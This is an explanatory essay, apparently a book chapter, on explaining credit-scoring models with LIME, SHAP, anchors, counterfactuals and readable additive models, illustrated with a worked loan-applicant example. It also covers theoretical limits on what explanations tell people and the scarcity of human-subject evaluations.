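Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The model was right 94% of the time on messages outside its training data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group.

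Even a short explanation like this takes a lot of computation. In 2016, LIME took up to three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction by an ensemble of 1,000 trees, running 5,000 invented inputs through the ensemble to do so. The clerk who needs an hour to score one applicant by hand would need more than six months of non-stop work to score 5,000.

### Dividing the score among the features

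SHAP needs the model, the applicant's file and a group of people to compare her with. It uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and divides among them the gap between her score and the comparison group's average score.

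The software starts from that average. It then puts in her values one feature at a time and notes how far the average score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which features are already in place, so the software does this for every possible order and averages the results. The attribution φ for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out *i*. The value v(S) is the average score when the features in S have her values and the others have values from the comparison group. The second bracket is therefore the effect of adding feature *i* to the ones already in place. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

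Four features can be ordered in 24 ways but form only 16 sets to evaluate. Thirty features form more than a billion sets, so the software usually estimates the result from a sample or uses a shortcut suited to the type of model.

For the scorecard, the order makes no difference because each feature adds or subtracts its points regardless of the other features. The formula then simplifies to the feature's weight times the difference between her value and the average. Suppose applicants on average earn 3,000 euros, pay 700 on debts, have missed 0.5 payments and have lived at the same address for four years. The average score is 400.

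| Feature | Hers | Average | Points per unit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,400 | 3,000 | 0.05 | −30 |
| Monthly debt payments | 900 | 700 | −0.1 | −20 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −40 | −20 |
| Years at current address | 2 | 4 | 10 | −20 |
| Total | | | | −90 |

The attributions always add up to the difference between her score and the average, here 310 − 400 = −90. The lender could tell her: "Your score was 90 points below average. Your income accounts for 30 of those points, and your debts, your missed payment and your short time at your address account for 20 each."

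Her income added 120 points in the lender's own calculation, but SHAP gives it −30. Both figures are right, because SHAP compares her income's contribution with that of an average income, which would have added 150 points.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a prediction meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not shrink if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof takes v(S) as given, and computing v(S) requires choosing how to fill in the features outside S. The software can draw their values from the whole comparison group, which may combine her low income with a millionaire's debts. Or it can draw only on people who resemble her in the features in S, which is more realistic but harder to estimate. The widely used shap package takes the first, simpler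 approach, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) note in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

### A rule that nearly always gives the same result

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) criticizes weighted sums like those from LIME because readers can't tell how far from the original case they still apply. It proposes anchors instead, which are if-then rules, so anyone can check whether a case meets their conditions. An anchor's *precision* is the share of cases meeting its conditions that get the same decision as the original case. Its *coverage* is the share of all cases that meet its conditions.

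The software starts with no conditions. It tries adding each fact about the applicant in turn, estimates the precision from a sample of files, and keeps the fact that raises precision most. It repeats this until the samples give enough confidence that the precision has reached a target, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. For the scorecard, the search might go as follows (the percentages are invented).

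| Conditions | Matching applicants refused |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| At least one missed payment | 58% |
| The same, and an income of 2,400 euros or less | 81% |
| The same, and debt payments of 900 euros or more | 96% |

The lender could tell her: "We refuse 96% of applicants who have missed a payment, earn 2,400 euros or less and pay 900 euros or more on their debts." The other 4% have all lived at their address for at least four years, long enough to make up the missing points. Adding "less than four years at the address" to the rule would remove the exceptions, but the rule would then cover fewer people.

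An anchor explains why the refusal was to be expected, but not how to avoid it. If the applicant earned 2,500 euros, the rule would no longer apply to her, but she would score 315 points and the lender would still refuse her.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried the method on a model of 400 trees trained on Lending Club loans. For some loans, a single condition was enough: if the borrower's FICO score, a common American credit score, was 649 or less, the model predicted a bad loan. One anchor for a good loan required both a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. The software has to divide such numbers into bands before it can produce a rule, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, warns that this can create arbitrary thresholds.

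### The nearest file that the lender would approve

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes telling people what would have had to be different. Sandra Wachter, who had argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation, was one of its authors. The software needs the model, the applicant's file and the desired outcome. It then looks for the changed file x′ that solves

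minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 330

where *x* is her real file, *f* is the score and *d* is a measure of distance. In practice, the software tries many changed files and moves towards ones that are both closer to hers and nearer to the threshold. Because this is a search by trial, it may settle on a file that the lender would approve but that isn't the nearest one, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

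She is 20 points short, and changing a single fact could close the gap in several ways:

- 400 euros more monthly income,
- 200 euros less in monthly debt payments,
- no missed payment, which would take her to 350,
- two more years at her address.

To decide which of these is nearest, the software has to compare euros with years. The 2017 paper suggests dividing each change by how much the feature typically varies among applicants, and then adding up the results:

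d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the distances between each applicant's value and the median value. Suppose it is 800 euros for income, 250 euros for debt payments and two years for time at an address. The income change has a distance of 0.5, the debt change 0.8 and the address change 1. The lender would tell her, "We would have approved your loan if you had earned 2,800 euros a month."

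The formula fails for missed payments if more than half of all applicants have none, because the median and the MAD are then both zero and the software can't divide by zero. Somebody has to decide by hand how large a change one missed payment is.

### One penalty and two correct answers

All the methods so far have worked on a rule in which each feature counts separately. Suppose the lender adds a penalty of 40 points for anyone who earns less than 2,500 euros and also pays more than 800 on debts. The applicant meets both conditions, so her score falls from 310 to 270.

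SHAP can compare her with one reference person who has average values and so meets neither condition. If the software puts in her income first, there is no penalty yet, because the debts are still the reference person's 700 euros, and the whole 40 points come off when it puts in her debts. In the opposite order, they come off when it puts in her income. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns −20 to each feature. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2022), derives the same averaging from first principles.

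With the earlier attributions included, income now gets −50, debts −40, and the other two features −20 each. These add up to −130, which is 270 − 400.

But if she cut her debt payments to 800 euros or raised her income to 2,500, the entire penalty would disappear. If she read the −40 for debts as the number of points she could win back, she would expect average debt payments of 700 euros to raise her score to 310, which would still mean a refusal. Her score would actually rise to 330, because she would gain 20 points for the smaller payments and 40 for avoiding the penalty.

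The attribution is still correct. It measures how much each fact contributes to the gap between her and the reference person, so two facts that cause a penalty together have to share it. The counterfactual shows what would have changed the decision. Her missed payment also illustrates the difference. Its attribution is −20 with or without the penalty, but removing the missed payment was enough for approval without the penalty and only brings her to 310 with it.

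A local surrogate gives yet another answer, which depends on how large a neighbourhood the software uses. If the software varies her income and debts by no more than 50 euros, every variation incurs the penalty, and the fitted sum does not show that she could avoid it. If it varies them by up to 500 euros, some variations avoid the penalty, and income appears to be worth more than five points per 100 euros.

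Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) distinguish two aims of explanation in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. A list of the main reasons is meant to justify a refusal by naming what counted most against the applicant, while a counterfactual is meant to help her get a different result next time. They observe that lenders rarely discuss the choice between the two, or even recognise that they are making one.

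### Who chooses the comparison

Even within a single method, the explanation depends on choices unrelated to the model. The next table uses the scorecard without the penalty again and compares the applicant with three references. The second is the group of people who only just passed, which American lenders may use to pick their reasons. The third is an applicant who earns 5,000 euros, has no debts or missed payments, and has lived at the same address for 20 years.

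| Compared with | Their score | Income | Debts | Missed payments | Address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 400 | −30 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| People who only just passed | 335 | +5 | −15 | −25 | +10 |
| A near-perfect applicant | 750 | −130 | −90 | −40 | −180 |

The main reason for her refusal is her income in the first row, her missed payment in the second and her address in the third, and the arithmetic is correct in every row. According to Nair and colleagues, it is common to use a reference with values at or near the maximum, as in the third row, though they think something like the median would be more reasonable. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point.

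Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same effect in an ensemble trained on simulated credit records. One applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. The late payments were the largest factor when the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Credit use became the largest factor when the comparison was with people who had passed despite a more similar payment history, and who used 27% of their credit on average.

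The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* also lets lenders compare a refused applicant with all applicants, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results. An American lender could therefore use either of the first two rows, and so cite either her income or her missed payment as the reason, but the third row would be hard to defend.

The lender also decides which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that a feature can switch from counting for an applicant to counting against her when SHAP explains a credit model's yes-or-no decision instead of its score. The change is milder in the scorecard example. From the average applicant's 400 points, it takes all four of her facts to produce a refusal, so whichever fact is added last changes the decision. SHAP therefore assigns each fact a quarter of the responsibility,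 and income no longer stands out.

A counterfactual depends on the choice of distance measure, just as other explanations can depend on the choice of reference group. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* tests several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an admission test score of 18.3. Under one measure, the student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 to reach an average prediction, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Under another, the student's grade average stayed the same, but the test score had to rise to 34.9.

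Somebody also has to decide which features the software may change. In the same experiment, race was an input, and the counterfactuals for black students included being white. This revealed that the model treated them differently because of their race. A lender that allowed only changes people can make themselves would give more practical advice, but it would never discover such treatment. Even practical advice can fail if features change together. If the applicant moved to another city for a job that paid 400 euros more, she would gain 20 points for income and lose 20 for her address.

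The law mostly leaves these choices to the lender, or to whoever wrote its software. Barocas and colleagues point out that one lender could treat a year in the same job as equal to $5,000 of income and another, with different customers, could treat it as equal to $10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice. They also worry that a lender could pick a counterfactual that leads to the loan with the interest rate most profitable for itself, without mentioning what it would take to get a cheaper one.

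*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) would let applicants choose who they are compared with. In its example, a loan applicant called Ruth compares herself with successful applicants who share her demographics. She learns that the amount she asked for slightly helped her, even though it was above their average, but that the length of the loan, which was about twice their average, counted heavily against her. If she can't accept a shorter loan, she can compare herself with people who got longer ones.

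Günther and colleagues would leave the choice with the provider but require the provider to state what people may conclude from the explanation. Their sample letter, based on old German credit data, advises an applicant to save 100 marks. It adds that any larger amount will also work, that the advice will not work if the applicant opens a current account, and that a new job might also change the result.

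### Building a model that people can read

The lender could avoid much of this by using a readable model from the start, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urges for high-stakes decisions. Such a model can still be built from data. To make a conventional scorecard, developers divide each feature into bands and compare how common each band is among people who defaulted and people who didn't. Suppose 30% of defaulters had missed a payment, compared with 10% of the others. The *weight of evidence* for the missed-payment band is the natural logarithm of 30/10, or about 1.1. For the band with no missed payments, it is the natural logarithm of 70/90, or about −0.25.

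The features overlap because people with heavy debts also tend to miss payments. Developers therefore use logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to find a multiplier for each feature that takes the others into account. If the multiplier for missed payments is 0.9 and the lender uses a scale of 40 points per unit, a missed payment lowers the score by about 40 points and a clean record raises it by about 9.

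On such a card, a band gives the same number of points whatever else is in the file. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of someone who uses 85% of their available credit. That usage has the same weight of evidence whether the person has a spotless fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent late payments.

An *additive model* keeps the features separate but replaces the bands with curves:

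f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Developers can build an additive model by training 500 trees as before but allowing each tree only one question. Each tree then uses a single feature, so the developers can add up all the trees about income to get one curve that shows the points for any income. The model has at most 500 cut-offs instead of 31,500, and four charts show everything it does. An applicant can read off the charts what a change in one feature would do, which the penalty made impossible. For additive models, SHAP gives the same curves, shifted so that each averages zero.

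If two features matter in combination, developers can add a term for that pair and show it as a small table. Thirty features form 435 pairs, so a model stays readable only if developers keep just a few. The lender's penalty is one such term, and the applicant's statement would list it separately.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting points | 300 |
| Income of 2,400 euros | +120 |
| Debt payments of 900 euros | −90 |
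| One missed payment | −40 |
| Two years at current address | +20 |
| Income below 2,500 euros and debt payments above 800 | −40 |
| Total | 270 |

Nobody has to split the penalty between income and debts, and she can see that it would go away if either condition no longer applied. But if the law requires the main reasons, the lender still has to choose what to compare her deductions with. The largest deduction on her statement is 90 points for debt payments, but the average applicant loses 70 points for the same thing.

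## When is a short explanation true of a complex model?

An explanation of why a lender refused an applicant can be correct for her own file and still mislead her about other files, which are often the ones she cares about. If she asks whether another 100 euros a month would have changed the decision, she is asking about a file that the lender never scored. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues prove that the most common kinds of short explanation generally can't answer such questions unless she also knows that the model is simple in some respect.

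### Two models with the same explanation

Let x be the applicant's monthly income in thousands of euros, and let x₀ be her present income, 2.4. Compare two models that use only income:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x − 50(x − x₀)²

At x₀ the bracket in g is zero, so both models give her a score of 2.4. Both also have a slope of 1 at x₀, because the slope of f is 1 everywhere and the slope of g is 1 − 100(x − x₀). If the lender explains a decision by giving her the score and the slope, she gets the same explanation from both models: "Your score is 2.4, and more income raises it."

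An extra 100 euros of income is a step of 0.1. Under f, her score rises by 0.1. Under g, it falls by 0.4, since 0.1 − 50 × 0.01 = −0.4. With g, the advice that more income raises her score is true only for increases of less than 20 euros. The lender reported the slope correctly in both cases, but she could not have known how large an increase it would hold for.

### What makes an explanation informative

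The definition that Günther and colleagues use starts with what the applicant already knows. Suppose she knows only that the lender uses some decision tree. Then F, the set of all models she has to consider, contains every decision tree. She can narrow this set in two steps:

1. She learns her score and keeps only the models that would have given her that score. Call this set F_predict.
2. She reads the explanation and keeps only those models in F_predict for which the same explanation would also be correct. Call this set F_explain.

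If F_explain is smaller than F_predict, the explanation is *non-trivial*, because she has ruled out at least one model. But she may have learned very little. A tree's score stays flat until a value crosses a cut-off, so its slope at her file is almost certainly zero. If the lender reports this slope, she can rule out trees with a cut-off at exactly her income, but not trees with a cut-off one euro higher.

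An explanation is *informative* if it narrows down what the model could do with other files. This means that if we draw a list of files at random, there is some chance that a model in F_predict gives them a pattern of scores that no model in F_explain gives them.

Under this definition, a letter that only repeats her score is perfectly accurate but uninformative. So is a letter that explains the slope of the scorecard to someone who already has the full table of points. An explanation can easily be informative when the score is a straight line in income. If she knows that she has 310 points and that each extra euro of income always adds 0.05, she can work out that an income of 2,500 euros would give her 315.

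### Which explanations pass the test

Günther and colleagues applied the definition to four kinds of explanation: gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. A *gradient* is the list of slopes at her file, one for each feature.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable (smooth) function, even one with a limit on its slope | She knows limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
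| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | She knows a limit on the depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | She knows a limit on the depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | The model is any decision tree |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | A decision tree of any depth, or any differentiable function | She knows a limit on the depth, or a limit on the slope together with the counterfactual's score |
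| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | | The model is any decision tree or differentiable function |

The negative results have similar proofs, which start with any finite list of other files and any scores the model might give them. None of these files is identical to the applicant's, so there is a small gap around hers. A smooth function can bend inside this gap until it has the slope in the explanation, and a sufficiently deep tree can give every file on the list its own tiny leaf. The explanation can therefore fit the model whatever scores the listed files receive.

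This applies even to additive models, for which SHAP recovers the curve for each feature. If the income curve can jump anywhere, an applicant can't infer anything about an income of 2,401 euros from the SHAP value for 2,400. A lender that publishes the whole curve avoids this problem. Collecting more explanations doesn't help much either. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). Refused applicants who pooled their letters would still need to know something about the model's complexity.

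The two exceptions in the table work because each covers a whole region of files. If an anchor always holds, every file that meets its conditions gets the same decision. If a counterfactual is certainly the nearest file that the lender would approve, every closer file would be refused. On the scorecard, with the distance measure used before and leaving missed payments aside, the nearest approval was an income of 2,800 euros, at a distance of 0.5. The applicant can conclude that 200 euros more income and 50 euros less in debt payments wouldn't have been enough, because the distance of that change is only 0.45. It would have brought her to 325 points. But search software usually can't guarantee that it has found the nearest file.

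An explanation can pass the test without being useful. The lender's 500 trees of depth 6 are equivalent to a single tree of depth at most 3,000, so SHAP formally counts as informative about a model known to stay within that depth. But the proof relies on lists with more files than the tree has leaves, and a tree of this depth can have 2³⁰⁰⁰ leaves, a number with 904 digits. Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement and leave open how to measure how much information an explanation gives.

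### What the applicant can do with a limit

Suppose the lender guarantees that its score changes by at most 0.1 points per euro of income. The applicant was 20 points short. From her score, the threshold and this limit alone, she can conclude that no change of less than 200 euros in her income could have led to approval, however the model works. She can't conclude that 200 euros would have been enough, and on the scorecard she would need 400.

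A counterfactual lets her conclude more. If the lender adds that an income of 2,900 euros would have given her 335 points, she knows this is five points above the threshold. Losing five points would take a change of more than 50 euros, so she would also have been approved at any income from 2,850 to 2,950 euros, if the rest of her file had stayed the same. Without the limit on the slope, she could conclude only that she would have been approved at 2,900 euros.

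The slope at her own file becomes useful when she knows how fast it can change. If the slope is 1 and changes by at most β per unit of income, a raise of h increases her score by at least

h − βh²/2

For a raise of 100 euros, h is 0.1, and the result is positive if β is below 20. The slope of g changes by 100 per unit, so a lender using g couldn't promise that the raise would help.

A lender with a tree-based model can't give a limit on the score's slope, because the score jumps at every cut-off. It could instead give the applicant a range of files for which the decision stays the same.

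### Attributions and the direction of a change

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that people can infer little about the effects of changing a feature from its attribution. They studied methods with two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average, and in a model that sums a separate term for each feature, each attribution depends only on its own feature. SHAP and integrated gradients, a method often used for neural networks, have both properties.

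Suppose the applicant wants to know whether more income would raise or lower her score, and she has only the attribution for income. She might adopt the rule that a positive attribution means more income helps. The quality of such a rule depends on how often it detects models in which income helps (its sensitivity) and how often it correctly recognises models in which income doesn't (its specificity). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, every rule satisfies

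specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both figures describe the worst case. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

Suppose a model scores applicants using only their income, and one applicant earns 2,400 euros. The SHAP attribution for income is that applicant's score minus the average score. It does not depend on whether the score rises or falls with income at 2,400 euros.

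A worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned fairly simple functions from those datasets, which would fit the later theorems.

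Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To find out how another 100 euros of income would have changed the output, the lender can raise the income in the applicant's file from 2,400 to 2,500 euros and run the model once. More general questions take more runs. For a model with a known limit on its slope, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out, with over 90% reliability, whether small changes in ten features can noticeably change the output.

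An auditor can also use a limit on the slope to decide how closely to space the tests. If the score can't change by more than 0.1 points per euro, a dip of five points needs at least 50 euros to go down and another 50 to come back up. An auditor who tests the income every 50 euros therefore can't miss such a dip.

### Different reasons for the same decision

In interviews reported in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they came across conflicting explanations in their daily work. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues give an example in which four methods produced four clearly different charts to explain one model's prediction for one person. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.

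Disagreement between methods doesn't prove any of them wrong, since SHAP and counterfactuals answer different questions. A single method giving different answers to the same question is more worrying. SHAP software usually has to estimate its attributions from a sample of people, and another sample can produce another result. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP five times for each person without changing the model, using samples of 100 people. For one type of neural network on a large credit dataset, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. On two much smaller datasets, one of them also about credit, the most important feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs.

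The lender could hide this variation by always using the same sample, but the main reason in its letter would still depend on which sample it picked. It would do better to repeat the calculation with different samples and name a main reason only if the result is stable. For a model with four features, the lender can avoid part of the problem by evaluating all 16 sets of features against the whole comparison group.

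Retraining can also change the reasons. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider features that carry much the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. When software trains a model, random choices can decide which of the two it relies on more. A ranking of the features then can't have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it matches each trained model.
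- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same after retraining.
- It is complete, meaning that it always puts one feature above the other.

If one trained model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio, faithful rankings of the two must differ, so they can't also be stable. Caraker and colleagues verified this proof with the proof-checking language Lean, and they found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

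One recommendation is to average the attributions over at least 25 models and report a tie where the order isn't clear. This is sensible for someone studying what predicts default, but less suitable for a refused applicant, because the lender used one particular model to refuse her and the average may not describe that model. The lender could solve this by making its decisions with the average of all 25 models, but it would then have an even larger model to explain.

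### Explanations that hide what a model does

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative uses of explanations from adversarial ones. A developer looking for bugs wants an accurate explanation, but a lender that has refused an applicant may prefer one the applicant can't use against it. Because there are many plausible explanations, the lender can pick a convenient one without saying anything false. It can choose the method, the settings, the comparison group, and which of several equally accurate models to use. In an experiment on a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a collection of decision trees performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could produce different explanations of the same prediction for the two models.

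The way the lender groups its data can also change the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, sorted ages into 12 ranges and gave everyone in a range the same age before running SHAP. For one person, age fell from first to fifth in importance, although the model was the same. A company worried about an age discrimination claim could search for groupings that make age look less important. Ordinary grouping seems to distort explanations less. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that ordinary grouping noticeably changed most SHAP attributions but hardly changed the order of the features.

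SHAP and LIME run invented files through the model, and these files often look unlike any real person's. Hwang, Bell and colleagues describe an attack published in 2020 that exploits this difference. The model can discriminate against real applicants but behave fairly on other inputs, so the explanation mostly reflects the fair behaviour.

A result by Günther and colleagues shows why this is possible even with simple models. Suppose two features always have the same value in real files, so all real people lie on a diagonal line when the two are plotted. The usual version of SHAP mixes values from different people, so its attributions also depend on the model's scores away from the line. A developer can change those scores to get the attributions they want without changing the decision for any real person.

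An auditor who can run the model could detect some of these tricks. But Bordt and colleagues point out that such an auditor doesn't need the lender's explanation and can test directly whether the model discriminates. An applicant can't do either of these checks because they have only the letter.

### Should the lender use a readable model instead?

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations shouldn't use models that need a separate explanation for such decisions. An explanation that matched the model completely could replace it. If the explanation matches the model for only 90% of people, it is wrong for the other 10%, and a refused applicant can't tell which group she belongs to. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because people can read the actual rule used to make the decision.

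The argument is strongest against surrogates, which are meant to copy the model. A counterfactual that the lender has tested is true, although it covers only one changed file.

Rudin argues that the usual defence of complex models, that they predict better, is a myth for many problems with well-structured data and meaningful features. When many different models predict about equally well, Rudin expects that at least one will often be readable. The Lending Club test supports this view for credit. The diabetes experiment by Bordt and colleagues is also consistent with it, although a small standard dataset is a poor guide to a large lender's records.

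These results are too few to show how much accuracy lenders in general would lose, and even a small loss can matter. If a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year, a model that is half a percentage point less accurate gets 500 more of them wrong, and some of those errors will be refusing people who would have repaid. Rudin suggests that organisations using a black box could at least be required to report how accurate a readable model would be. This seems a reasonable minimum, because it would replace a general argument about accuracy with a figure for the particular kind of decision.

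The theorems give Rudin some support. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model allows useful local explanations for everyone only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this. If the lender has to keep the model simple anyway, it might as well use one that people can read. But a model can be simple in the theorems' sense and still be unreadable. A neural network with hundreds of features could have strict limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes, and its gradients would be informative even though nobody could read the network. A lender that needs such a network could still make some reliable statements about its decisions.

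Readable models leave the lender with discretion too. The lender still decides which features to include, where to put the boundaries between bands and which of several good scorecards to use. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings.

### Explanation cards

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther and colleagues suggest that lenders that keep a complex model attach a card to each explanation, stating how far the explanation holds and what people may conclude from it. The sample letter about saving 100 marks is one of these cards.

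For a counterfactual, the card covers three assumptions that a refused applicant is likely to make: that a larger improvement would also work, that the lender would give similar people the same advice, and that the advice still holds if other facts about her change a little, as they probably will before she applies again. The provider has to check each assumption against the model.

The second and third assumptions are the mathematically important ones. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative if the provider can give either a range around it within which the model always approves, or a range around the applicant's file within which the same change always turns a refusal into an approval. Knowing only that a larger improvement would work isn't enough, because this covers only people whose files otherwise match hers.

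A card for the ensemble might read:

> Our model rejected your application. It would have approved the application if your monthly debt payments had been 650 euros instead of 900. Any lower amount would also have worked, as long as your income was between 2,300 and 2,700 euros, you had missed only one payment and you had lived at your address for two to four years. Outside these limits, the result may be different, and we would have to run the model again.

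The lender can check this claim completely, because the ensemble's score changes only at its cut-offs. If the limits contain 400 cut-offs for income, 2,000 for debt payments and 300 for time at an address, there are about 240 million combinations, which a computer can test. With 30 features and ten cut-offs for each, there would be more than 10³⁰ combinations, so the lender would need a more efficient method of proof or a sample. If the lender tried 3,000 random files within the limits and the model approved them all, it could say with 95% confidence that the model would refuse fewer than 0.1% of such files.

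Cards for SHAP are more complicated. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. A chart of SHAP values for age may rise from left to right, which suggests that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But for one patient, raising only the age lowered the predicted risk. Changing the age can also change the attributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the chart for age doesn't show those changes.

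The card therefore adds two lines to the chart, marking the largest and smallest change in the prediction when the software varies only the age of the patient and of similar patients. If the lines are close together, the doctor can use the chart to estimate the effect of age on the prediction. If they are far apart, the chart is unreliable for this purpose, and a doctor who understands the card will not draw a false conclusion from it. Günther and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether people understand the card.

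### What has to come with a structural explanation

The theorems set a strict standard. Under the anchor for the scorecard, the lender refuses 96% of matching applicants. If the model could be any decision tree, this anchor counts as uninformative, because any particular group of applicants might all belong to the other 4%. Yet predicting a refusal for a randomly chosen matching applicant would be right 96% of the time. A debt adviser with many clients could use that figure, although it guarantees nothing to any one of them. Günther and colleagues would like to extend their framework to conclusions that are only probable. The theorems also currently cover only data in tables, not text or language models.

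An "uninformative" explanation is therefore one that leaves the applicant unable to be certain of anything beyond her own score unless someone tells her more about the model. It can still be true and useful. A structural explanation needs this added information about the model more than a statement about a single result does, because it describes how the model treats many files.

| What the lender tells the applicant | What it has to add | How someone with access to the model can check |
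|---|---|---|
| More income raises the score | Whether this is true at every income and whatever else is in the file, or where it fails | Confirm that training enforced it, or test on both sides of every income cut-off |
| Your income took 30 points off | The method, the comparison group, and a warning that a higher income may not win these points back | Repeat the calculation with other samples and comparison groups |
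| We refuse 96% of applicants like you | How many files the figure is based on and what the exceptions have in common | Run all recent files that match |
| Lower debt payments would have led to approval | How much her other facts can change before this stops being true | Test every combination within the limits, or a large random sample |

Some of these additions fit in half a sentence. A lender that trained its ensemble so that more income can never lower the score can write "always". If a lender can't find out whether a statement is true beyond the applicant's file, it should limit the statement to her file or leave it out.

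## Do explanations help people understand what a model does?

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping people understand it. Only experiments with people can show whether it helps, and researchers have rarely run them. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, 128 (0.7%) included any evaluation with people.

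Results from existing experiments are mixed. A short, readable rule makes it easier for people to predict what a model will do, but it doesn't reliably help them notice when the model is wrong. In several large experiments, people who saw the rule were less likely to notice the model's mistakes. People also tend to think they understand a model better than tests show.

### What researchers measure

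Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the refused applicant understands the lender's scorecard. The researcher could ask any of four kinds of question.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Here is another applicant's file. Will the lender approve it? |
| Counterfactual simulation | The lender refused you with 310 points. What would it have done if your debt payments had been 700 euros instead of 900? |
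| Error detection | Is there anything wrong with this decision? |
| Self-rated understanding | On a scale from 1 to 7, how well do you understand how the lender decides? |

Both kinds of simulation measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output. Someone who predicts well may still be bad at detecting errors. A person who has memorized the scorecard can predict every decision by applying its rules, without questioning whether an address should count.

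Self-ratings can be wrong in either direction. In *Better Together?* (2024), a study of how novices discuss AI systems, most participants rated their understanding the same before and after reading explanations, yet told the researchers it had improved. They had learned from the explanations how much there was to know, so they rated themselves more strictly. The paper also cites an experiment in which people who saw a model's workings did better on a test but rated their understanding lower.

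People can pass a simulation test, which asks them to predict a model's output, without understanding the model. LIME's explanations include the output, so participants can read the answer from the explanation. If the model is usually right, they can also predict its output by solving the problem themselves, for example by judging whether a film review is favourable. Careful researchers therefore test people on new cases and include equal numbers of the model's correct and incorrect predictions.

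Some researchers save money by using language models in place of participants, which reintroduces the second problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of programs that sort texts into categories. The program had got half the test cases wrong, so always choosing the correct category would have scored 50%. On several datasets the language models scored over 70% without seeing any explanation or example, which means they shared many of the program's mistakes. Explanations changed their answers only slightly. Such a test therefore reveals little about what a person would learn from an explanation.

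### Readable models and odd apartments

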